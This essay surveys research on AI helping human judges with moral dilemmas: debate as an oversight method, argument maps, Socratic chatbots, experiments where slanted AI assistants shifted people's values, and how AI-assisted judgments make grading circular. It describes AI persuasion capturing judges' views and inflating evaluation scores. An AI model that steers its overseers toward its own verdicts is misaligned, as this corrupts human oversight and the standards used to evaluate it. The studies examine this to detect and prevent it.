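Researchers can measure whether a judge's opinion is stable without knowing who should get the kidney. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. If the judge is still switching sides after each new statement at the end of the debate, the method isn't working.

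The objection is that judges can settle on a verdict for bad reasons, such as who spoke first, how a debater framed the case, or which debater was more skilful. A developer who ran only one debate may then have recorded a verdict that came about by chance. There is evidence for each of these worries, although little of it comes from people judging moral questions.

### Does it matter who speaks first?

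In some of the 2025 debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates. With a fair judge, the second speaker should have won 145, give or take 17. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than that.

The design may have exaggerated this advantage by often giving the second speaker the easier side. The first speaker chose a side after reading about a judge who would dislike its belief, so it often argued against that belief. The second speaker had to take the opposite side, which would often have been the one most of the models favoured.

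Humans may have the opposite bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed for each, so the two in which the truthful side went first may just have been easier to solve.

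The order in which AIs answer can also affect their verdicts when there is no outside judge to persuade. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from Reddit, chosen because commenters disagreed about them. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of cases, compared with 28% to 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 was strongly inclined to go along with verdicts that others had already given.

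Irving and colleagues expected that speaking order might matter and proposed three remedies. Debaters can write their statements simultaneously, or debate twice and swap places. Judges who give scores instead of picking a winner could also give the disadvantaged speaker extra points, as players do in Go. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous statements and prepared each debate in both orders. If a judge's verdict on the kidney changes with the order, the developer should record the case as unsettled rather than average the two verdicts, which would hide the problem.

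### Style and skill

Swapping the order doesn't help if one side is better at arguing. Liu and colleagues tested this by rewriting one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to exploit the judge's attachment to the first thing they heard. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. The team kept only rewritten debates that shifted the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. The four tricks had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

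Only 30% of the judges correctly identified which side had used a trick. Those who did were less likely to pick that side than the others (48% versus 63%). Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence made them more accurate, but it suggests that judges can rely on such evidence when the rhetoric is good. In the kidney debate, judges could check factual claims against survival figures, but they have nothing comparable for assessing Red's and Blue's rival weightings.

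Differences in skill mattered in the 2025 experiment too. Excluding ties, o3 beat Gemini in 80% of their simultaneous debates, even though each argued both sides. Since the judge usually gave the same answer whoever was debating, skill can have decided only a minority of the questions. Using the same model for both debaters would reduce this problem, although one side may still suit its style better.

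### The missing experiment

In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked for experiments on whether debate helps biased human judges with moral questions. No known 2026 experiment has had people judge AI debates on such questions. The human judges in the studies by Carro's and Liu's teams decided questions about science and fictional crimes. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, existing debate studies on ambiguous moral questions don't examine whether the verdicts are justifiable.

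An experiment on debate about moral questions could use a partial answer key. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests building on a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and found that whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American affected the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could have people judge such résumés with and without a debate, and see whether debate shrinks or widens the gap in how they judge the two groups.

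The same test would work for the kidney, by changing the patients' names but keeping their ages, waiting times and medical records the same. A prejudiced judge might fail this test even if their verdict didn't depend on who spoke first. If a debate removed the effect of the names, it would have improved the judge's moral judgment in one respect, but it wouldn't have shown how much a year of waiting should count.

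## Can AI improve a judge's reasoning without recommending an answer?

AI can help judges think through a dilemma and leave the verdict to them. It can map the arguments, ask questions, or raise an objection that nobody on a panel has mentioned. Debaters, by contrast, try to win the judge over, and a mediator drafts the text that a group votes on. Helping only with the reasoning looks like a safer way to collect reference judgments, because the AI isn't trying to get a particular answer accepted.

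### What an argument map can settle

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, developed a theory of which claims on an argument map a reasonable person can accept. It looks only at which claims attack which others and ignores what they are about. Take three claims about kidneys:

- a: Doctors should rank patients by the years of life they would gain.
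- b: Ranking by years gained penalises people for being old. (b attacks a.)
- c: Older patients have already had their share of life. (c attacks b.)

In Dung's theory, a set of claims is defensible if no member attacks another and some member attacks back whenever an outside claim attacks one of them. Nothing attacks c, so the judge can accept it. Claim c attacks b, the only objection to a, so the judge can accept a as well. Claim b has no defence against c, so the accepted set is {a, c} and the ranking rule stands.

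Now someone adds a fourth claim:

- d: Many older patients have been ill since their youth, so they haven't had their share of life. (d attacks c.)

Nothing attacks d, so d defeats c. Without c to counter it, b defeats a, and the accepted set becomes {b, d}. The judge has to drop the rule, even though d doesn't mention it. People would probably have argued about a and b, but the map shows that the outcome depends on c. Whether to accept c is partly a factual question, since researchers can find out how many older patients have had long illnesses.

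Dung's theory rejects any claim that faces an unanswered attack. It therefore can't represent the view of a judge who agrees that the rule penalises age but thinks the extra years of life justify it. It also gives no way to choose between two claims that attack each other, such as "the younger patient would gain more years" and "the older patient has waited longer". Each claim answers the other's attack, so a judge may accept either. Bench-Capon notes that the theory identifies which points of view are defensible but often doesn't determine which to prefer.

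Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* therefore attaches a value to each claim. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* gives the rule that an attack fails if the judge prefers the attacked claim's value to the attacker's. Suppose claim a promotes survival, b promotes equal treatment, and c and d both concern fairness over a lifetime.

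| The judge's ranking | Claims the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| Survival above equal treatment | a, b, d |
| Equal treatment above survival | b, d |

Both judges accept that the rule penalises age, and both accept d. They disagree only about whether b is a good enough reason to give up the rule. A developer could use a record like this to mark down an AI that denies that the rule disadvantages older patients at all, whichever judge is right about the rule.

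But ranking values doesn't show how much of one a judge would give up for another. A judge who would give up one year of life for equal treatment, but not seven, can't express that by ranking one value above the other. In the earlier debate over one kidney, the verdict depended on whether a year of waiting was worth more than 0.6 of a year of life, and no diagram of boxes and lines can settle that. *GroundWork* (2026) reports the same problem in a user study. After participants sorted evidence into support and opposition, they still had to judge how much each piece should matter, and the structure of the argument didn't help them do it.

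### How well do language models draw maps?

Drawing a map by hand takes time and training. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, have a language model do it in stages. The model lists the claims in a text and picks out the main conclusion. It looks for claims that support or attack the conclusion, then for claims that support or attack those, and continues until it finds no more. Further steps fill in premises that the writer left unstated and separate objections to a claim from objections to an inference. (Red's reply in the kidney debate, that Blue had made the wrong comparison, was an objection to an inference.)

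The system doesn't allow loops, because a claim shouldn't end up supporting itself. This rule also prevents the system from showing that two claims attack each other, as the claims about survival and waiting do.

Pirozelli and colleagues tested the system on 42 textbook arguments, most only a few sentences long. It found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and got 80.6% of the links right, excluding arguments where its map and the textbook's shared fewer than two claims. It missed about 27% of the claims in the textbook's maps, though often only because it merged two sentences that the textbook kept separate.

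It did much worse on student essays, which are longer. Even when the researchers supplied the claims, it scored 23 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented links. An earlier system trained for this kind of task scored 56 without that help. The tests used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so newer models may do better. The maps also varied considerably between runs, and the team suggests drafting several and keeping the most coherent.

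Other researchers have found more specific faults. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), language models marked more claims in research papers than human annotators did, which would clutter a map. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that even the best models have had trouble detecting implicit criticism and have matched arguments to the wrong claims. People often criticize implicitly when they talk about values. The patient who had kept failing kidneys working through healthy habits was objecting to a rule about age. Someone could tell that story without mentioning the rule, and a model might then leave the objection off the map.

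### Does a map make people reason better?

Most of the evidence comes from teaching. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied 105 first-year students at Princeton who spent 12 weeks mapping arguments from philosophy papers, including well-known articles on abortion and on killing versus letting die. On a reasoning test from the US law school entrance exam, these students got 2.6 more questions right after the course than before it. A comparison group of 56 students improved by 0.5. A grader who didn't know who had taken the course judged that the essays by its students showed a better understanding of the arguments.

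The students weren't randomly assigned to the course, and they spent over five hours a week on exercises and got detailed feedback, so some of the gain may have come from hard work and good teaching. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* reports a controlled trial with 81 psychology students, in which some learned argument mapping, some learned to write ordinary outlines, and some got no training. Compared with the untrained group, the mapping group did better at evaluating arguments and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group did better at analysis and inductive reasoning. Writing down the structure of an argument seems to help even without a diagram. Larger trials would give stronger evidence, but they are rare. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education, found that 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

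These students learned by drawing the maps themselves. A judge who receives a finished map from an AI doesn't do that work and so may not get the same benefit.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested finished maps by giving 204 people puzzles with known answers. Each person answered a puzzle, read an AI's reasoning either as a map or as text, and could then change the answer. The reasoning was the same in both formats and led to a wrong answer in 5 of the 15 puzzles.

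On verbal logic puzzles, people who saw maps were 14 percentage points less likely to follow the AI into a wrong answer and 13 points more likely to replace its wrong answer with the right one. The benefit came from the hard puzzles. On visual puzzles, where people had to complete a pattern of shapes, maps made such corrections 23 points less likely. Yet people were less satisfied with maps on the verbal puzzles and more satisfied with them on the visual ones, so a developer can't find the more effective format by asking judges which they like.

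A value dilemma is closer to the verbal puzzles, where maps helped by making mistakes easier to see. The team checked 60 maps that GPT-5.4 had drafted for wrong answers and found that 43% contained false or invented evidence and 50% contained a wrong conclusion drawn from sound evidence. Maps for correct answers had almost no such errors. This benefit may not carry over to a value dilemma, because an AI could draw one map for the younger patient and another for the older with no false evidence or bad inference in either.

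A map that leads to only one answer is also much like consultancy, in which judges tended to believe whatever the single adviser argued. For a value dilemma, the map would need to include the case for each option.

### An adviser or a questioner?

Philosophers have proposed two different ways for AI to help with moral decisions. The first, in Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), starts from the "ideal observer", an imaginary person who knows every relevant fact and has no bias. The AI adviser would come as close to this ideal as a machine can, but would work from the user's own principles. A judge choosing between patients might tell it that years of life matter most and that nobody should lose priority for being poor. It would then gather the facts and recommend the patient who best fits those principles.

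An AI adviser could correct many of a judge's errors of fact and consistency without recommending an answer. But a dilemma is often hard because the judge's principles conflict and the judge doesn't know which should take priority. If the adviser settles that conflict, it has done the weighing that the developer wanted a human to do.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that an adviser of this kind leaves people too passive and does little to improve their moral reasoning. They propose an assistant that mostly asks questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the decision to the person using it. It might ask what evidence a judge has about older patients' survival, what the judge means by "fair", or whether the conclusion follows from the reasons.

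### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested something like the Socratic assistant in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They put 1,173 people in the United States into 391 groups of three to discuss a public policy, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and help them state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video. Manon Revel, one of the senior authors, had earlier proposed such "AI reflectors" as an aid to democracy.

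The team scored each discussion with the Discourse Quality Index, whose criteria include giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. They report differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups whose members had watched the video (d = 0.31) or reflected alone (d = 0.27). An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

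Reflecting alone didn't detectably improve the discussions. It made people less confident that they understood the policy, which may be healthy, but it also left them with slightly more extreme positions than the people who watched the video. When people think alone, they may mostly collect reasons for what they already believe. The chatbot's follow-up questions seem to have helped counter that tendency.

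Discourse quality scores don't measure correctness, so a group could score well by respectfully giving elaborate reasons for a kidney rule based on false survival figures. The chatbot couldn't search the web and was instructed to tell people to look facts up themselves. The scoring is also a slight concern because the same AI model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and graded the discussions, so it may give higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. The team reports good agreement when it compared Gemma's scores with those of another Google model and had humans check 108 messages.

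After the reflection stage, people who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for opponents and a better understanding of their reasons than people who had reflected alone. Most such differences faded after everyone had taken part in a discussion. *Agora*, the tool for practising consensus-finding with AI personas, had a related effect in a test with 44 students. Students who could hear the reasons behind the personas' predicted support reported more perspective-taking than those who saw only the level of support, and they wrote policies that acknowledged more viewpoints.

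The chatbot mainly helped groups that disagreed at the start. In groups without opposing views, discussion quality was about the same whether or not people had used it. So it may help least when the members of a panel share a prejudice.

### An AI that disagrees

An AI could also supply the missing disagreement itself. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 people in South Korea in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups made company decisions, such as whom to promote. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. Juniors believed the seniors would decide whether juniors got a bonus, so they had reason to fear that disagreeing would lose them the money.

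Every group made one decision without AI and one with an AI in the chat that gently questioned the majority's view every eight turns. In half of the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this, so juniors should have been able to dissent safely.

When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised than without AI and were more satisfied with the decision. One said it was a relief not to be the only person who stood out. But juniors who could send private messages felt less safe expressing disagreement. Their average score for psychological safety was 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 for juniors without AI and 4.08 for those whose AI only made its own counterarguments. They were also less satisfied and felt more marginalised.

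The interviews suggest why. Seniors paid less attention to the AI's messages because no person was behind them, and one said, "I just kind of ignored it." A junior had hoped the AI would give an opinion more authority, but the group dismissed it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) draws on the same experiment to argue that anonymity can protect people from retaliation but take away their sense of owning the contribution.

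The exact scores are uncertain because each AI condition had only 12 juniors. The AI made dissent more comfortable, but the counterarguments had little visible effect on the decisions, which followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time in every condition. The experiment can't show whether dissent should have had more influence, because the decisions had no right answer.

An ethics panel can have a similar hierarchy. A nurse who disagrees with a senior surgeon about a transplant might welcome an AI that raises objections of its own. But if the AI presents the nurse's objection as its own, the surgeon may find it easier to ignore, and the panel won't know that someone who cares for dialysis patients holds that view.

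### Who decides what goes on the map?

An AI can influence a verdict without recommending one. In the kidney example, adding d changed the accepted set from {a, c} to {b, d}. An AI that left d off the map would have led the judge to keep the ranking rule, and a judge who checked that shorter map would have found every attack correctly drawn. AI-drafted maps vary between runs, so whether d appears could even be a matter of chance.

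Questions can also steer a judge. "How many more years would the younger patient gain?" and "What do we owe someone who has waited six years?" are both reasonable, but they direct the judge's attention to different patients. Questioning a belief suggests that it is doubtful, so an assistant that keeps asking why age should matter, and never why waiting should, is in effect arguing for the patient who has waited. Lara and Deckers's assistant has this problem as much as any other.

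Defenders can reply that no neutral alternative exists. A person who writes a briefing for a panel also chooses what to include, and unaided judges may rely on whatever comes to mind first. That is true, but one AI model might draft maps for thousands of judges, and its omissions could push them all the same way, whereas different people's omissions would partly cancel out.

Li and colleagues offer some reassurance. Right after the reflection stage, 30% of the people who had talked to the chatbot had changed how strongly they agreed with the policy, compared with 17% of those who had watched the video. By the end of the discussion, people in all the conditions had moved about equally far in the same direction, so the chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that discussion would have produced anyway. But the team designed the chatbot to be neutral, and they warn that their results don't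 apply to ordinary commercial chatbots, which are built to answer questions. They also didn't compare chatbots that asked different questions, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of questions matters.

Judges could list their own considerations before they see the AI's map, then add any it lacks. A judge who had already thought of d would notice that it was missing. This wouldn't help with considerations that none of the judges had thought of, which are the ones they most need the AI for.

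## How much does AI help change the judges' own values?

A judge who lists every consideration before seeing an AI's map may still weigh those considerations differently afterwards. In the kidney debate, raising the value of a year of waiting from 0.5 to 0.7 of a year of life was enough to give the organ to the older patient. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI can shift people's values in this way and whether the shift lasts.

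They used different instructions to create two versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. One argued from a duty-based view, in which some harmful acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. The other argued from a consequence-based view, in which the right act is the one that leaves people best off overall.

124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two AI versions, assigned at random, and gave a verdict after each discussion. On average, each person exchanged about 49 messages with the AI. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

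### Two inclinations, measured separately

The simplest measure of someone's moral inclinations is how often they accept a harmful act for a greater good. But someone who would kill one patient to save five may care a great deal about the five, or may have little aversion to killing. Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method Conway and Gawronski published in 2013, to distinguish these two explanations.

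In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to be worth it, so both count against it. The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U. If they don't, they follow duty and reject the harm with probability D, and otherwise they accept it. This gives:

P(reject, no conflict) = U + (1 − U) × D

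P(reject, conflict) = (1 − U) × D

Solving for the two inclinations:

U = P(reject, no conflict) − P(reject, conflict)

D = P(reject, conflict) / (1 − U)

Suppose one judge rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 dilemmas without a conflict and 4 of the 10 with a conflict. Then U = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Another judge rejects it in 4 of the 10 dilemmas of each kind, so U = 0 and D = 0.4. The first judge cares about both duty and consequences, while the second ignores consequences and has only a weak objection to harm. A simple count would miss this difference because both judges accepted the harm in 6 of the 10 conflict dilemmas.

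The table shows the average scores, rescaled so that 0 is the average for all participants over the three sessions.

| AI argued from | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duties | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

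Each AI strengthened the inclination it argued for and had no significant effect on the other. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by d = 0.90 on duty and d = 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 on duty and 0.73 on consequences. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.90 means a random person from the duty group would score higher on duty than a random person from the other group about 74% of the time. With a difference of 0.53, that falls to about 65%.

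Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments rather than just going along with the AI. That is plausible, but the last session used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier verdicts. The team also suggests that the effect on duty fades while the effect on consequences holds steady, but the scores fell by 0.23 for duty and 0.16 for consequences, and that difference is too small to support the claim. The experiment had no group without AI, but practice alone can't explain why two randomly assigned groups moved apart.

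The researchers designed both AIs to argue one way, so the results show what a consistently slanted assistant can do rather than what an ordinary one does. But the principles a developer gives a model to constrain its behaviour may also slant it, and Lyu and colleagues worry that users would adopt those principles from the model.

### Views on policies the AI never mentioned

A second experiment, with 274 people in the United States, tested whether the change carried over to new questions. This time, one group judged the dilemmas without AI. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, such as legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination and the death penalty, on a scale from 1 to 7.

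Compared with the group that had no AI, people who had talked to the duty-based AI had a stronger inclination towards duty (d = 0.77). The consequence-based AI raised the inclination towards consequences (d = 0.67). To estimate how these changes affected people's views on the policies, the team multiplied two quantities:

indirect effect = (change in the inclination) × (change in policy support per unit of the inclination)

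The duty-based AI, through its effect on duty, lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. For example, this effect lowered agreement with a right to abortion by 0.52 points and with compulsory organ donation after death by 0.43 points. The consequence-based AI had no significant indirect effect on support for any policy.

Lyu and colleagues think the duty-based AI made people more wary of approving anything new, because voting for a policy feels like taking part in any harm it does, while leaving things alone does not. The AI didn't simply make people more conservative or more liberal, since the policies don't belong to one political side. If they are right, a panel that had practised with such an AI might favour the old kidney rule over the 2014 reform just because it was already in place.

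This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the inclinations. Random assignment shows that the AI changed the inclinations, but the link from inclinations to policy views is only a correlation between people's answers. An indirect effect also doesn't show that support differed between the groups. Still, AI help may affect a judge's later verdicts, including ones nobody would think of as assisted.

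### An argument against whatever you said

People may also change their minds after reading a single argument. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path.

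The participants were 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. At first, 64.6% approved of pulling the switch and 26.9% of pushing the man. Everyone then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud, and answered again. This time, 32.3% reversed their judgment about pulling the switch and 36.9% about pushing the man.

In the footbridge version, 48 people switched sides after reading one prepared text. Only 35 had approved of pushing the man at first, so at least 13 must have gone from rejecting the push to approving of it.

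Older people reversed their judgments more often than younger people, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08 across both versions):

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23.2% | 39.2% |
| Footbridge | 32.1% | 40.5% |

Older people's ratings moved significantly further than younger people's in the switch version, but not in the footbridge version. Older people who reversed their footbridge judgment scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. The effect of age is hard to separate from unfamiliarity with the technology, since 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group.

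People who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment in both versions. In the switch version, so were people with low confidence. Trust in AI didn't predict reversals. Developers most want to help judges with the dilemmas they find hardest, but those may be the ones where AI help is most likely to change the verdict, whether or not it should.

The experiment had no group that read a counterargument written by a person, and no group that answered again without reading any counterargument. Some people might have changed their answer anyway, and a human argument might have worked just as well. Tamura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. But even an AI that is no more persuasive than a person could push every panel in the same direction, as with argument maps.

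### When written reasons make the help worse

A field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, suggests that judges don't resist bad advice better when the AI explains itself. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 other screeners decide which of 48 health proposals should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with written reasons.

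Screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons on criteria that called for personal judgment, but the reasons made no difference on factual criteria. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

The results on decision quality changed as the team revised its analysis. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. In the 2026 revision, which *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) discusses, the recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons. Screeners who saw reasons spent less effort on the proposals and overruled the AI less often when it was wrong, especially in borderline cases. They also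 rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have kept, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026).

De Freitas and colleagues suggest leaving out the AI's reasons when people screen ideas. A bare recommendation can make a screener agree more often with an expert panel, but it would make little sense for value dilemmas because it gives a judge nothing to think about. If the judge adopts it, the developer has recorded the AI's verdict as the judge's own.

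*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google DeepMind, found a more useful compromise. Raters checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The study compared nine forms of AI help with no help, and focused on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low.

The study tested for over-reliance, which happens when an assistant's wrong answer makes people less accurate than they would have been alone. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and evidence were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Seeing two AI arguments for opposite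 answers neither helped nor hurt accuracy, perhaps because raters ignored the arguments.

When the team repeated the experiment with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Help that works for a new panel may therefore need retesting a few months later.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters might always defer to the AI if it gives them an answer with a persuasive explanation. For the kidney dilemma, Jain's results favour showing judges the survival figures and records of past offers without a recommendation. But Jain's raters were checking facts, and the team could detect over-reliance only because it knew which sentences were accurate.

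### Correction or capture?

Suppose two judges in the kidney debate switch from the younger patient to the older. The first switches after accepting that the younger patient will probably get another good offer soon. This is a correction, because the judge has responded to a relevant fact. The second switches because of Red's phrase about six years of dialysis. This may be a capture, in which the AI's influence has replaced the judge's own weighing, unless the judge learned something new from the phrase.

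A developer sees only that both judges switched. The size of a shift doesn't help, because:

observed shift = correction + capture

The duty-based AI raised people's duty scores by 0.83, but that shift could be all correction, all capture or any mixture of the two. Its size doesn't tell us which, because how far a judge should move depends on how mistaken they were to begin with. Nor does how long it lasts, since people can hold on to a prejudice for decades. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish sensible changes of mind from undue persuasion.

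The developer can look for capture by asking judges, without the AI present, why they changed their minds. Judges who can't explain the change probably haven't been corrected, but an explanation may only repeat what the AI wrote, as might have happened with the screeners who saw written reasons. Changing the case is more informative. If a judge chose the older patient because the younger one would soon get another offer, the developer can add that the younger patient has a rare tissue type and may never get another offer. A judge who relied on that reason should at least hesitate.

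The developer can also present judges with the best argument against their new verdict. Tamura's participants heard an argument against their first answer but none against their second, so those who switched back might have been following whoever spoke last. This test can give the wrong result in both directions, because a captured judge may stubbornly keep the new verdict and a skilful opponent may talk a judge out of a genuine correction.

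Another test is to tell judges how the help worked and ask whether they still stand by their verdict. Tamura and colleagues told people afterwards that the researchers had prepared arguments against both answers, and that the AI hadn't found anyone's judgment to be wrong. Asking the trolley questions again at that point would have shown how many people wanted to return to their first answer. But people assess the process with the values it has given them, so those whose values changed will usually approve of the change. It would also help to ask judges beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept.

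### What if the AI had argued the other way?

All of these tests rely on what a judge says after the AI has already influenced them. A developer can avoid this problem by giving similar groups of judges assistants that argue for opposite answers. Suppose half the judges favour the older patient at first. If 75% do so after an assistant argues for the older patient, and 70% do so after one argues for the younger, then something other than the assistants' advocacy is moving them, perhaps a fact that both assistants mentioned. If the figures are 75% and 25%, each assistant has moved judges toward its own answer, and the verdict depends on which assistant a judge got.

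Lyu's first experiment comes close to this test, and its result looks like the second case. The two groups had almost the same inclinations before they talked to the AIs, and random assignment determined which way those inclinations moved. Under the formulas above, a stronger inclination towards duty makes people reject the harm more often when duty and consequences conflict, and a stronger inclination towards consequences makes them accept it more often. The two AIs therefore pushed verdicts on the same ten dilemmas in opposite directions, so they can't both have been moving people towards the right answers, if those dilemmas have any.

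A more charitable interpretation is that each AI may have drawn attention to something people had been neglecting, and someone who talked to both might have ended up taking duty and consequences more seriously. The first experiment is compatible with this, because neither AI significantly weakened the inclination it argued against. The second experiment counts against it, because people who had talked to the duty-based AI cared less about consequences than people who had used no AI (d = −0.75).

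Even on the charitable interpretation, a developer couldn't use either group's verdicts as reference judgments, because each group had heard only half the case. Some people may well have been corrected, but the averages don't show which ones.

A natural next experiment would have the same judges talk to both AIs, with half starting with each AI. A verdict that depended on which AI came last would count as unsettled. If the order made no difference, that would be some evidence of correction, although two versions of one model could still leave out the same consideration.

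## What goes wrong when AI-assisted judgments are used to grade AI?

When an AI changes a judge's mind, the new opinion may be better or worse than the old one. If a developer then grades the AI against that opinion, the grading is also circular, because part of the standard came from the AI.

Circularity is easiest to see when judges get help from the same model they are grading. It can also arise when the helper is a different model trained on similar data in a similar way, or when judges work alone but hold views they picked up from AI in the past. A developer can also introduce it by having AI answer on people's behalf instead of asking them.

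### A better grade for the same answers

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates what help can do to a grade. A developer writes 100 versions of the kidney dilemma with different ages, waiting times and survival estimates. Unassisted judges favour the younger patient at rate h, and the AI does so at rate a. Help from the AI moves the judges a fraction w of the way towards the AI's rate, so:

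assisted judges' rate = h + w × (a − h)

measured gap = a − assisted judges' rate = (1 − w) × (a − h)

Suppose unassisted judges favour the younger patient in 50 of 100 cases (h = 0.50), the AI does so in 80 (a = 0.80), and assistance moves the judges 30% of the way towards the AI's rate (w = 0.3). The assisted judges' rate is then 0.59. The AI now appears to be 0.21 away from human judgment, rather than the 0.30 that separates it from the unassisted judges, even though none of its answers have changed.

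Circularity can also change which AI wins a comparison. Suppose a rival favours the younger patient at a rate of 0.35. That is 0.15 away from the unassisted judges' rate, so the rival easily beats the first AI. But it is 0.24 away from the assisted judges' rate, so the first AI wins at 0.21 away. The company that supplies the helper gains an advantage, even if nobody intended it.

The same numbers could also mean that the judges were relying on false survival figures, the AI corrected some of those figures, and 80 out of 100 is right. In that case, the unassisted judges were off by 0.30, and the help brought them 0.09 closer to the truth. But if 50 out of 100 was right, the help made an accurate standard less accurate and hid part of the AI's error. The rates are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish correction from capture.

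The model also leaves out individual cases. Out of 100 cases, two judges could each favour the younger patient in 80 and still disagree on 40.

### How far do people move?

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 people. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some participants worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

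The team then used people's labels to grade the models. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and surplus labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels people chose with its help. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. If a perfect score of 1 means no gap, then GPT-4's help closed this much of it:

(0.79 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 60%

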